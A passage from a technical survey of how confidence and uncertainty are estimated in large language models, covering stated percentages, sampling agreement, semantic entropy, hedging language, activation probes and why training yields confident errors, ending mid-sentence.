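Developers offer many mainstream models only through restricted interfaces that withhold the internal data from which a confidence value could be read (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). According to Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, commercial reasoning services don't return probabilities for the reasoning tokens, and the three commercial models they tested returned only a summary of the reasoning. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, see a trend towards less access. Computing overhead can't be the main reason, since exporting an uncertainty figure for every token added only about 2.4% in their set-up.

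Token probabilities can still be the best choice when they are available and the answer is a short label. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared them with stated confidence for detecting unsafe text and hallucinations, using a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable cases. Stated confidence caught 15.5% of the bad cases when the model reasoned first and 10% when it didn't. Token probabilities did better in both modes. Stated values cluster on a few round numbers, which presumably makes such a strict threshold hard to set.

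### Asking the model whether its own answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used a method now known as P(True). The evaluator shows the model a question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence value. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) used a closely related method on arithmetic questions such as 952 − 55.

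The verdict is a single token, so the length of the answer no longer distorts the confidence value, and "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" should get similar values. This method requires one more short pass through the model. A variant that uses more computation also includes several newly sampled answers in the prompt for comparison.

P(True) still needs token probabilities, and the same model writes the answer and judges it. If the model learned a strong association between Australia and Sydney from its training text, that association affects both the answer and the judgment.

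One version for reasoning models doesn't use token probabilities. Instead, a second pass reads the whole chain of reasoning and gives a confidence from 1 to 100. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared three such prompts with three that request a percentage alongside the answer. The second pass improved results very little for the extra computation it requires. In mathematics, the best second-pass prompt reached an AUROC (the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one) of 0.738, against 0.732 for a plain request made with the answer. The plain request was slightly ahead in science and engineering, and the second pass led by less than 0.02 in the humanities.

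### Stated percentages

Asking for a percentage works with any model, uses only a few extra tokens, and is the easiest method to vary. The prompt can request reasoning first, or several candidate answers with a probability for each. Wang and Zhang describe a stricter form of the second variant, which adds the option "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For a question about a capital city, the reply might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15.

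Stated numbers are coarse, as Dai and Wang's finding about GPT-5.2 and its favourite 95 showed. If token probabilities are available, they can refine them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* starts the confidence with "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each digit d that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

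If 9 has probability 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, then c is 0.88. Even when a model would print 9 every time, c varies with the probabilities it assigns to the digits.

The deeper weakness, according to Wang and Zhang, is that the number may reflect a communication style learned in training instead of the model's actual uncertainty. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that asking for a confidence value in mathematical problems can change the model's chain of reasoning and lower its accuracy or make it overconfident.

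The worst result for stated confidence comes from Mason and Anand. They gave four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half with checkable answers and half designed to provoke invention, for instance about diseases and people that don't exist. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below chance, and the models were most confident in plausible inventions. Stated confidence still carried information, since reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72. But several studies of reasoning models have found that higher confidence tends to accompany correct answers on ordinary exam questions, and a user can't reliably tell which kind of question the model has been given, and so when to reverse the ranking. The sample and the models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

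### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach uses the agreement between repeated answers rather than the model's statements about itself. The evaluator asks the same question n times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the most common answer's share of the samples as the confidence. If ten samples give Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice, the confidence in Canberra is 0.5. Researchers call this self-consistency.

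The sampling must be random, because if the software always picked the most probable token, all ten samples would be identical and the confidence would be 1 whatever the model's uncertainty. The estimate is also noisy. If a model produces Canberra exactly half the time, the confidence computed from ten samples will be from 0.3 to 0.7 about 89% of the time.

Generating ten samples takes ten times as much computation as generating one. This hardly matters for a short answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per sample, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the amount of computation prohibitive.

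Counting matching answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Multiple-choice letters and final numbers are easy to match. In free text, a program that compares strings would wrongly count "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as different answers.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. In the form that Wang and Zhang give, it works like this:

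1. Sample M answers to the same question.
2. For each pair of answers, use a separate language model to test whether the first implies the second and the second implies the first.
3. Put two answers in the same group if both implications hold.
4. For each group k, compute its share p_k, the number of answers in the group divided by M.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares:

$$U = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

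With ten answers in groups of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and

$$U = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. An entropy of 1.03 nats is about what 2.8 equally common meanings would produce, because e raised to the power 1.03 is 2.8. For ten samples, entropy ranges from 0, when every answer means the same thing, to 2.30, when every answer means something different. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which had an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three samples.

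Entropy uses more of the sample than agreement does. Ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2 have the same agreement, 0.5, as ten split into groups of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but the first set has an entropy of 1.03 and the second 1.50. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) still prefers agreement, because grouping takes a lot of computation and the share of the largest group gives much the same information. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so testing every pair in both directions takes 90 comparisons. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant for cases where token probabilities are available, which weights each group by the probability of its sentences instead of by a count.

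The grouping can go wrong. A test that requires two answers to imply each other may separate "Canberra" from "Canberra, which became the seat of parliament in 1927", since the first doesn't imply the second. It may also merge two long answers that differ in one crucial date. Long answers also need to be split into smaller units. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, measures how strongly the other samples contradict each sentence of a reply, and later methods break replies into single factual claims.

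Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer to that question gets the same value. In the example, users who received Canberra and users who received Sydney would all see 1.03. Tao and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their main comparison for this reason and because of the computation it requires.

A more serious limit of sampling is that both agreement and entropy miss any error the model makes consistently. The entropy is 0 whether all ten samples are Canberra or all ten are Sydney. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and its answers vary across samples on 30 of them but repeat the same mistake on the other 10. Declining every question with an entropy above zero removes the 30 errors but leaves the 10, which have the same entropy as correct answers that the model gives every time. Popular misconceptions are an obvious source of such errors, because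 the training text repeats them.

A model may give the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, so some methods try to get more varied answers. SPUQ rewords the prompt and varies the randomness between samples, on the theory that a well-founded answer should stay the same under small changes in the input. Other methods, including MUSE and Cross-CheckGPT, compare answers from several models. This can catch an error that one model makes every time, provided the others don't make it too.

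### Confidence in words

Most users never see a percentage or an entropy, so they judge a model's confidence from its wording, such as "probably", "I think", or an unqualified statement. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) distinguished a model's certainty, by some internal measure, from the assertiveness of its language. To measure assertiveness, they had 14 people rate 800 texts, ranging from newspaper comments to model-written arguments, and trained an automatic scorer on the ratings. Its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods. They then had GPT-4 assess political statements from a set of 12,800 that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated.

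When the model's internal certainty was low, its explanations were still far too assertive. The automatic assertiveness scores correlated strongly with how assertive people found the text, but only very weakly with internal certainty, so the tone was a poor guide to how certain the model was. The models are now old, and their confident tone in written explanations of political claims may not carry over to other tasks.

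A model might still use hedges consistently, but with its own meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 90%, a user could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They instructed each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when it was uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had an LLM judge check which ones contradicted it. They took the share that did not as the model's internal confidence in the sentence.

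The internal confidence was then averaged over all sentences containing a given phrase. If "probably" appears in three sentences with internal confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. Sentences without a hedge were treated as sharing a phrase of their own. If a model used hedges consistently, even with meanings of its own, each phrase's value would stay the same across tasks and differ clearly from the values of other phrases.

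| Model | Error on new questions, same task | Error on a different task | Spread between phrases | Agreement in ranking across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Each error is the average gap between a phrase's value and the internal confidence of new sentences that contain it. Within a task, the errors were fairly small, between 0.08 and 0.16 across all 13 models. On a different task they rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so a phrase that corresponded to 70% confidence in one subject could correspond to 50% in another.

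The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their mean. It was low everywhere, from 0.08 to 0.29. If a model's phrases averaged 80% with a spread of 0.08, most would be within about six points of that average, and readers could hardly use them to tell likely claims from doubtful ones. Larger models had steadier phrases but no wider spread.

Most models put their confidence phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency comes from the single difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it held steady for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Telling the model in the prompt that it had good insight into its own uncertainty made the phrases harder to distinguish.

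All these numbers are based on internal confidence measured as agreement among samples, so a sentence containing an error that recurs across samples counts as highly confident. The study shows whether a hedge matches how much the model's answers vary, which isn't quite the same as how likely they are to be wrong.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank probability words largely as people do, with "unlikely" below "probable", but attach distorted probabilities to them. A model can also interpret these words consistently without being well calibrated.

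Hedging words gave the best confidence values in the largest comparison of single-answer methods. Tao and colleagues had 80 models answer MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in many subjects, and computed confidence from token probabilities, from a number the model stated, and from the wording of the answer, which a separate LLM judge turned into a number. The wording-based method was roughly 10% better than the next-best method on both AUROC and calibration error.

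The two results are more compatible than they seem. Liu and Cohan found that the presence of a hedge carries more information than the choice of hedge, and a judge scoring a whole reply can use that coarse difference. The judge may also have picked up something other than uncertainty. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge rated those replies as highly uncertain. Many of them were wrong, so part of the 10% lead comes from spotting malformed answers. Tao and colleagues tested the judge itself only on a small scale.

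Hedges in the reasoning are informative too. Pandey and colleagues counted hedging expressions ("maybe", "not sure") and checking expressions ("let me verify") in the reasoning of seven models, and computed

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks} + 1}$$

Of 5,455 answers, a quarter came from reasoning with no hedges, and 96% of those were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. How useful the absence of hedges is as a sign of a correct answer depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 53% of its answers without hedging in its reasoning, and 98% of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven unhedged reasoning summaries, and three of them led to wrong answers.

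### Which method leads, and when

For reasoning models, the most useful comparison of stated confidence with agreement is in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. It covers three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks. With several samples, stated confidence means the average percentage among samples that gave the majority answer. The combined method is the plain average of that number and the agreement. The AUROCs were:

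| Method | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Suppose two samples both say Canberra, with stated confidence of 80% and 90%. The average stated confidence is 0.85 and the agreement is 1, so the combined value is their average, 0.925. If the second sample says Sydney instead, the stated confidence for Canberra is 0.8 and the agreement is 0.5, so the combined value for Canberra falls to 0.65. The two signals overlapped least with few samples and in mathematics, which is where combining them helped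 most. The exact weighting made little difference as long as both signals contributed.

Agreement did better than stated confidence on some tasks. With eight samples, it scored 0.668 on law, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence, and 0.900 compared with 0.817 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME figures are rough because that set has only 60 problems, but the law set has 1,101 questions. Someone using a model for legal questions therefore has good reason to generate the extra samples.

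Pandey and colleagues made a similar comparison using semantic entropy, with ten samples per question, on three multiple-choice tests. Averaged over their seven models, a single stated percentage had an AUROC of 0.745 and semantic entropy 0.741, so the extra samples gave no improvement on this measure. Semantic entropy did better, at 0.899 against 0.877, on a second measure, which tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system declines more and more of the doubtful ones. Their own method, which adds the hedging ratio to the stated percentage, needs only one answer and reached 0.790 on AUROC and 0.899 on the second measure. It had no significant advantage over a simpler mixture of stated confidence and reasoning length, which had an AUROC of 0.775.

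Hedging cues are less dependable than this result suggests. In the three-model study, the second-pass prompt to look for hedges and signs of certainty in the reasoning performed worst of the six prompts in every field. Words such as "maybe" are common in long reasoning, which may be why counting them against checks works better than asking a judge for an impression.

How well a method works also depends on the form of the question. Wang and Zhang ran 24 output-only methods on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every case. On multiple-choice questions, methods that make the model compare all the listed options did better. On open questions, the better methods generally had the model weigh several candidate answers, averaged stated confidence over samples, or combined different signals. Tao and colleagues found that the subject matters too, with AUROCs more than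 10% higher in fields such as mathematics and physics than in law and history for all three of their methods.

Stated confidence was misleading for the remaining cases, the inventions. Mason and Anand got better results from the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token, which reached an AUROC of 0.757 on the same 200 questions. They also simulated a reviewer who can check 30% of the answers. Without checks, 75.8% of the outputs were acceptable. Sending the reviewer the answers with the most uncertain tokens raised this to 90.2%, while sending the longest answers instead raised it to 87.6%.

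However, token entropy failed on citations. The models produced invented references with low entropy and real ones, which require particular names and dates, with higher entropy, so ranking by entropy flagged the real references first. Checking whether each cited work exists, and using entropy only for the other questions, brought the figure to 91.8%.

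## Whether a model carries an internal signal of what it knows

Stated percentages, hedges and repeated samples all come from a model's output. Anyone with the model's files can also examine the numbers it computes before producing that output. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for every token. These numbers are called activations. If the activations differ between questions the model is about to get right and questions it is about to get wrong, the model contains information about its own reliability, even if its wording doesn't show it.

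### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a difference. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, build a very simple one:

1. Give the model a question and record one layer's activations, h, at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. After many questions, average the activations for the right answers (μ_true) and for the wrong ones (μ_false).
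4. Take the difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, as the "correctness direction".
5. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

In an invented case with two activations instead of thousands, the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, so their difference, w, is (2, 0) and their midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) falls 0.5 past the midpoint along w, slightly on the side of the right answers. Its second number has no effect, because the average of that number is the same for right and wrong answers.

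The score isn't a probability, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues judge it by AUROC. Other researchers use logistic regression, which gives a probability. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a logistic regression classifier to each layer and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a separate set of questions.

What a probe measures depends on its labels. The *LUMOS* probe judges an answer given with its question, whereas the probe in *No Answer Needed* predicts whether the model's answer will be correct before the model produces it. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe on whether a program is correct and another on whether the model's verdict about the program is correct. The second is closer to measuring epistemic fragility.

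Most of these probes are linear, meaning that they only add up weighted activations. A more powerful classifier might learn to solve the questions itself, and then its success would reveal little about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this reason for using linear probes. It also keeps all the activations from one question in either the training set or the test set, because activations from a single chain of reasoning are so alike that the test set would otherwise contain near-copies of training examples.

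A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. It does not show that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found information that models appear not to use. Probes for the correct option were right more often than the models' own answers, and probes for the option the model would choose were often more than 90% accurate. The activations could therefore indicate one option while the model picked another, although the probes' advantage over the models may come partly from their labelled training examples.

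A probe can also score well without distinguishing between questions. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's predictions had Brier scores (lower is better) from 0.157 for a small Qwen3 model to 0.121 for a larger one. If a model is right 86% of the time, predicting an 86% chance of a correct answer for every question scores 0.12.

### From unknown words to new subjects

Some earlier work addressed the narrower question of whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text has many good continuations. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty using a small model's activations. For example, a model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is correct. "Vänern is" has many good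 continuations, and no amount of knowledge would narrow them to one.

Ordinary text has no labels showing whether a model is unsure of the next token because it lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in several ways. One study used a larger model's predictions to create these labels. If LLaMA 7B was unsure of the next token and LLaMA 65B was almost certain, the small model's uncertainty was labeled as missing knowledge. If both were unsure, the text was labeled as open. Linear probes predicted the label with an AUROC above 0.9, and probes trained on Wikipedia articles still exceeded 0.8 on computer code. The study compared tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain, so the probes couldn't succeed by measuring that uncertainty alone. But it left out the in-between cases, which made the task easier, and a token on which the larger model was confidently wrong still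 counted as knowable.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used real answers instead of a stand-in, training probes for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on general trivia and testing them on other subjects. They compared the probes with each model's stated confidence and with predictors given only the question's text. On trivia, a text-only predictor was slightly better than the probe. On new subjects, the probe beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUROC points for birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 for the countries of cities, and 4 to 15 for Olympic medals. The text-only predictors had presumably learned which kinds of trivia questions the models tend to get wrong, which didn't help on other subjects. The activations contained a signal that was still useful there, and 160 questions were enough to find a fairly robust direction.

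No method could predict success on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The researchers conclude that correctness in facts and in arithmetic may be represented separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe's largest lead, 28 to 39 points, was on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. Word problems take several steps, and activations from before the first step probably contain little information about errors in later ones.

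Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being told to, and these replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also found directions that separate facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong, and this separation held when the surrounding text changed.

### A familiar name with an unknown fact

To learn what such a signal does, researchers have to change it and observe the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then altered the corresponding activity in the original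 model.

When they had the model simply continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it supplied pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and declined. According to their analysis, the second case works like this:

1. The format of a user's question to an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is the default.
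2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen "can't answer".
3. The mention of sport activates features that favour naming a sport.
4. Nothing suppresses "can't answer", so it outweighs the push towards a sport and the model declines.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Interventions mostly supported this account. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

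Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, describes how this mechanism can "misfire" without any intervention when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited "can't answer", so the model gave a plausible title instead of declining. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, it eventually declined. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, it declined without any intervention.

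So the model recognised the person, but the question was about a fact. The same mismatch could also explain invented birthdays and dissertation titles, but Lindsey and colleagues traced it only in Haiku.

The evidence for this signal has gaps. The researchers' method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, and turning up "unknown name" in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline. The "I don't know" signal also responds to more than knowledge. In August 2025, a follow-up on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, reported that the signal rises when the model plays a child, even for a question the model can normally answer.

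In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale whether errors about familiar subjects look different from correct answers inside the model. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts of this kind. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They classed an error as associated with the name if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

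| Type of error (LLaMA) | AUROC of detection methods | Errors on which the model declined after training to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Not associated with the name | 0.86–0.93 | 82% |
| Associated with the name | 0.48–0.69 | 33% |

The worst methods did no better than chance on associated errors. The sorting rule partly explains this, because it selects errors that depend on the name in much the same way as correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers when interventions were made at other points in the network, so the rule probably doesn't explain all of it.

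The errors that detectors miss, called associated errors, are also more common in answers about popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of its answers about those with the most. Other errors made up 34% of answers about the most viewed subjects, so roughly three in ten errors about those subjects were hard to detect.

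### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A model might learn to recognise such errors if training rewarded it for this. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (metacognition is the ability to judge one's own knowledge), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, to predict their own accuracy before answering. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical set MedMCQA and a generator of arithmetic problems. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly.

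They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, wherever they lie:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

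Each model read a question, and a probe at the end of the network produced a confidence value. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of weights added to the model to bring that value close to the original model's accuracy. The researchers held back whole topics for testing. The medical test used ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which is much closer to its training material, since that included easy addition and harder multiplication.

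Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of the rise may come from measuring confidence differently, because the first figure is based on percentages the models wrote and the second on the probe.

What the trained confidence followed depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B, with four options per question, the correlations were:

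| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, a neighbouring type | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On many of the medical questions, the model consistently chose the same wrong option, and its trained confidence was high. That confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was often close to zero.

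The ten models together showed the same division. On the medical and MMLU-Pro tests, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average, while on arithmetic it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on the other two subjects. In models trained on the other two, it followed consistency on all three. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training material. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

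Yax and colleagues compare accuracy-tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results on each topic. Such a record helps mainly with similar questions. Consistency is a state of the model itself, so it is available for any question, and the models learned to track it earlier in training than accuracy. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency-tracking remained but accuracy-tracking largely disappeared. The probe was therefore not just copying the final probabilities of the options.

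A model that learned a falsehood from its training text as firmly as it learned truths can produce the same internal signal for both, and Yax and colleagues conclude that such confident errors may be undetectable from internal signals. Sampling has the same limitation, so an internal signal of this kind may save the computation of ten samples but would probably miss many of the same errors.

The result also suggests that the direction in *No Answer Needed*, which carried over from trivia to cities and birth years, may measure how settled the model's answer is rather than whether it is correct. The link with "I don't know" responses fits this reading, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test consistency separately. Such a signal is still useful where settled answers are mostly right, and on the new medical topics it correlated with accuracy at 0.81.

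The experiment used small models with reduced numerical precision and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. The models also could not answer any questions while the added weights were in place, so the experiment shows what a model can learn to report about itself, which may differ from the information available to an unmodified model.

### The dispute over "Epistemia"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argued in December 2025 that language models do not evaluate anything. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which training sets how likely each step is and no step depends on whether the result is true. They identify seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgement: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. They call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic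 evaluation" and users feel they know something without having made any judgement.

The claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely" can be partly tested, and the evidence contradicts it as stated. The claim is that nothing inside a model monitors uncertainty, so no confidence signal lies behind the words "I'm not sure". In Haiku, however, changing the "known answer" features changed whether the model declined, so its "I apologize" did depend on an internal signal. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) adds behavioural evidence from models that were trained on diary entries and then asked to recall every entry by one person without inventing any. With enough scale, all the models tested showed that they could tell how much they knew.

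A defender of Epistemia could object that a probe is an external tool that needs labelled answers the model never sees. This is a fair objection to most probe studies, but it doesn't apply to the Haiku interventions, which used the model's own output as the test. The Epistemia paper also argues that a model can't withhold judgement because it must always produce text, but that text can be a refusal to answer.

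Their claim that true and false continuations have no internal difference has more support, at least for some errors. It is nearly right for errors that arise from familiar associations and for the medical questions on which Qwen kept choosing the same wrong option, but it is wrong for LLaMA's guesses about unfamiliar subjects, which detectors identified with an AUROC of up to 0.93. The signals researchers have found seem to track whether a model recognizes a subject, whether it recalls information about it, and how settled its answer is. Each of these predicts truth only to the extent that training made the model likely to be right.

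Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc also claim that Epistemia persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated. No probe could refute this, because it is a claim about what a model is and what its user skips. If it is true of every language model, it applies equally to one that flags nine in ten of its errors and one that flags none, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The probe results don't show that a model believes or understands anything, but we can measure how well a model separates its reliable claims from its unreliable ones without settling that question.

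Whatever the answer to that philosophical question, a signal inside the model helps users only if the reply reflects it. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, Haiku gave a title in quotation marks, with no sign that the "known answer" features were weaker than they had been for Michael Jordan.

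## Why training produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training favour confident guesses like Haiku's answer about Karpathy. Pretraining makes some false statements hard to avoid, and the tests developers use to compare finished models give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know".

### From judging statements to producing them

Judging whether a statement is true should be easier than producing true statements, because a system that produces only true statements has in effect already separated them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this argument by using the language model as a classifier.

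Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones, which includes "I don't know". The model gives every statement a probability. The classifier accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Half of its test consists of statements from the same source as the training text, which the argument assumes are all valid. The other half consists of false statements picked at random. If the classifier gets a share m of the test wrong, the share of false statements in the model's own output satisfies

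$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ is the gap between the share of the source text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

To derive the formula, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so they make up at least a share a of the model's output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share r of the source text. That text has a probability at or below 1/|E|, and the share of the model's output in this low range is within δ of r. Valid statements in this range make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output in this range must be false. False statements therefore make up at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ of the model's total output, and a + r equals 2m because the two halves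 of the test count equally.

The correction |V|/|E|, the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones, is small when a question has many more wrong replies than valid ones. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about 0.005. For a true-or-false question the correction is at least 1, which makes this bound useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

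The correction δ is a cruder form of calibration than the calibration of confidence scores, because it compares the model with its source text at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it usually makes simple changes that improve text prediction. For example, if statements above the threshold made up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the source text, scaling down their probabilities would make the model better at predicting text.

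Suppose the model never saw a person's birthday in training and gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and m is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

### Birthdays mentioned only once

A simple count in the training text gives an estimate of the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing about a name predicts a birthday, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method of Alan Turing's, which I. J. Good published in 1953. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 belong to species that appear only once in her notebook, the chance that her next bird is of a new species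 is about 20%.

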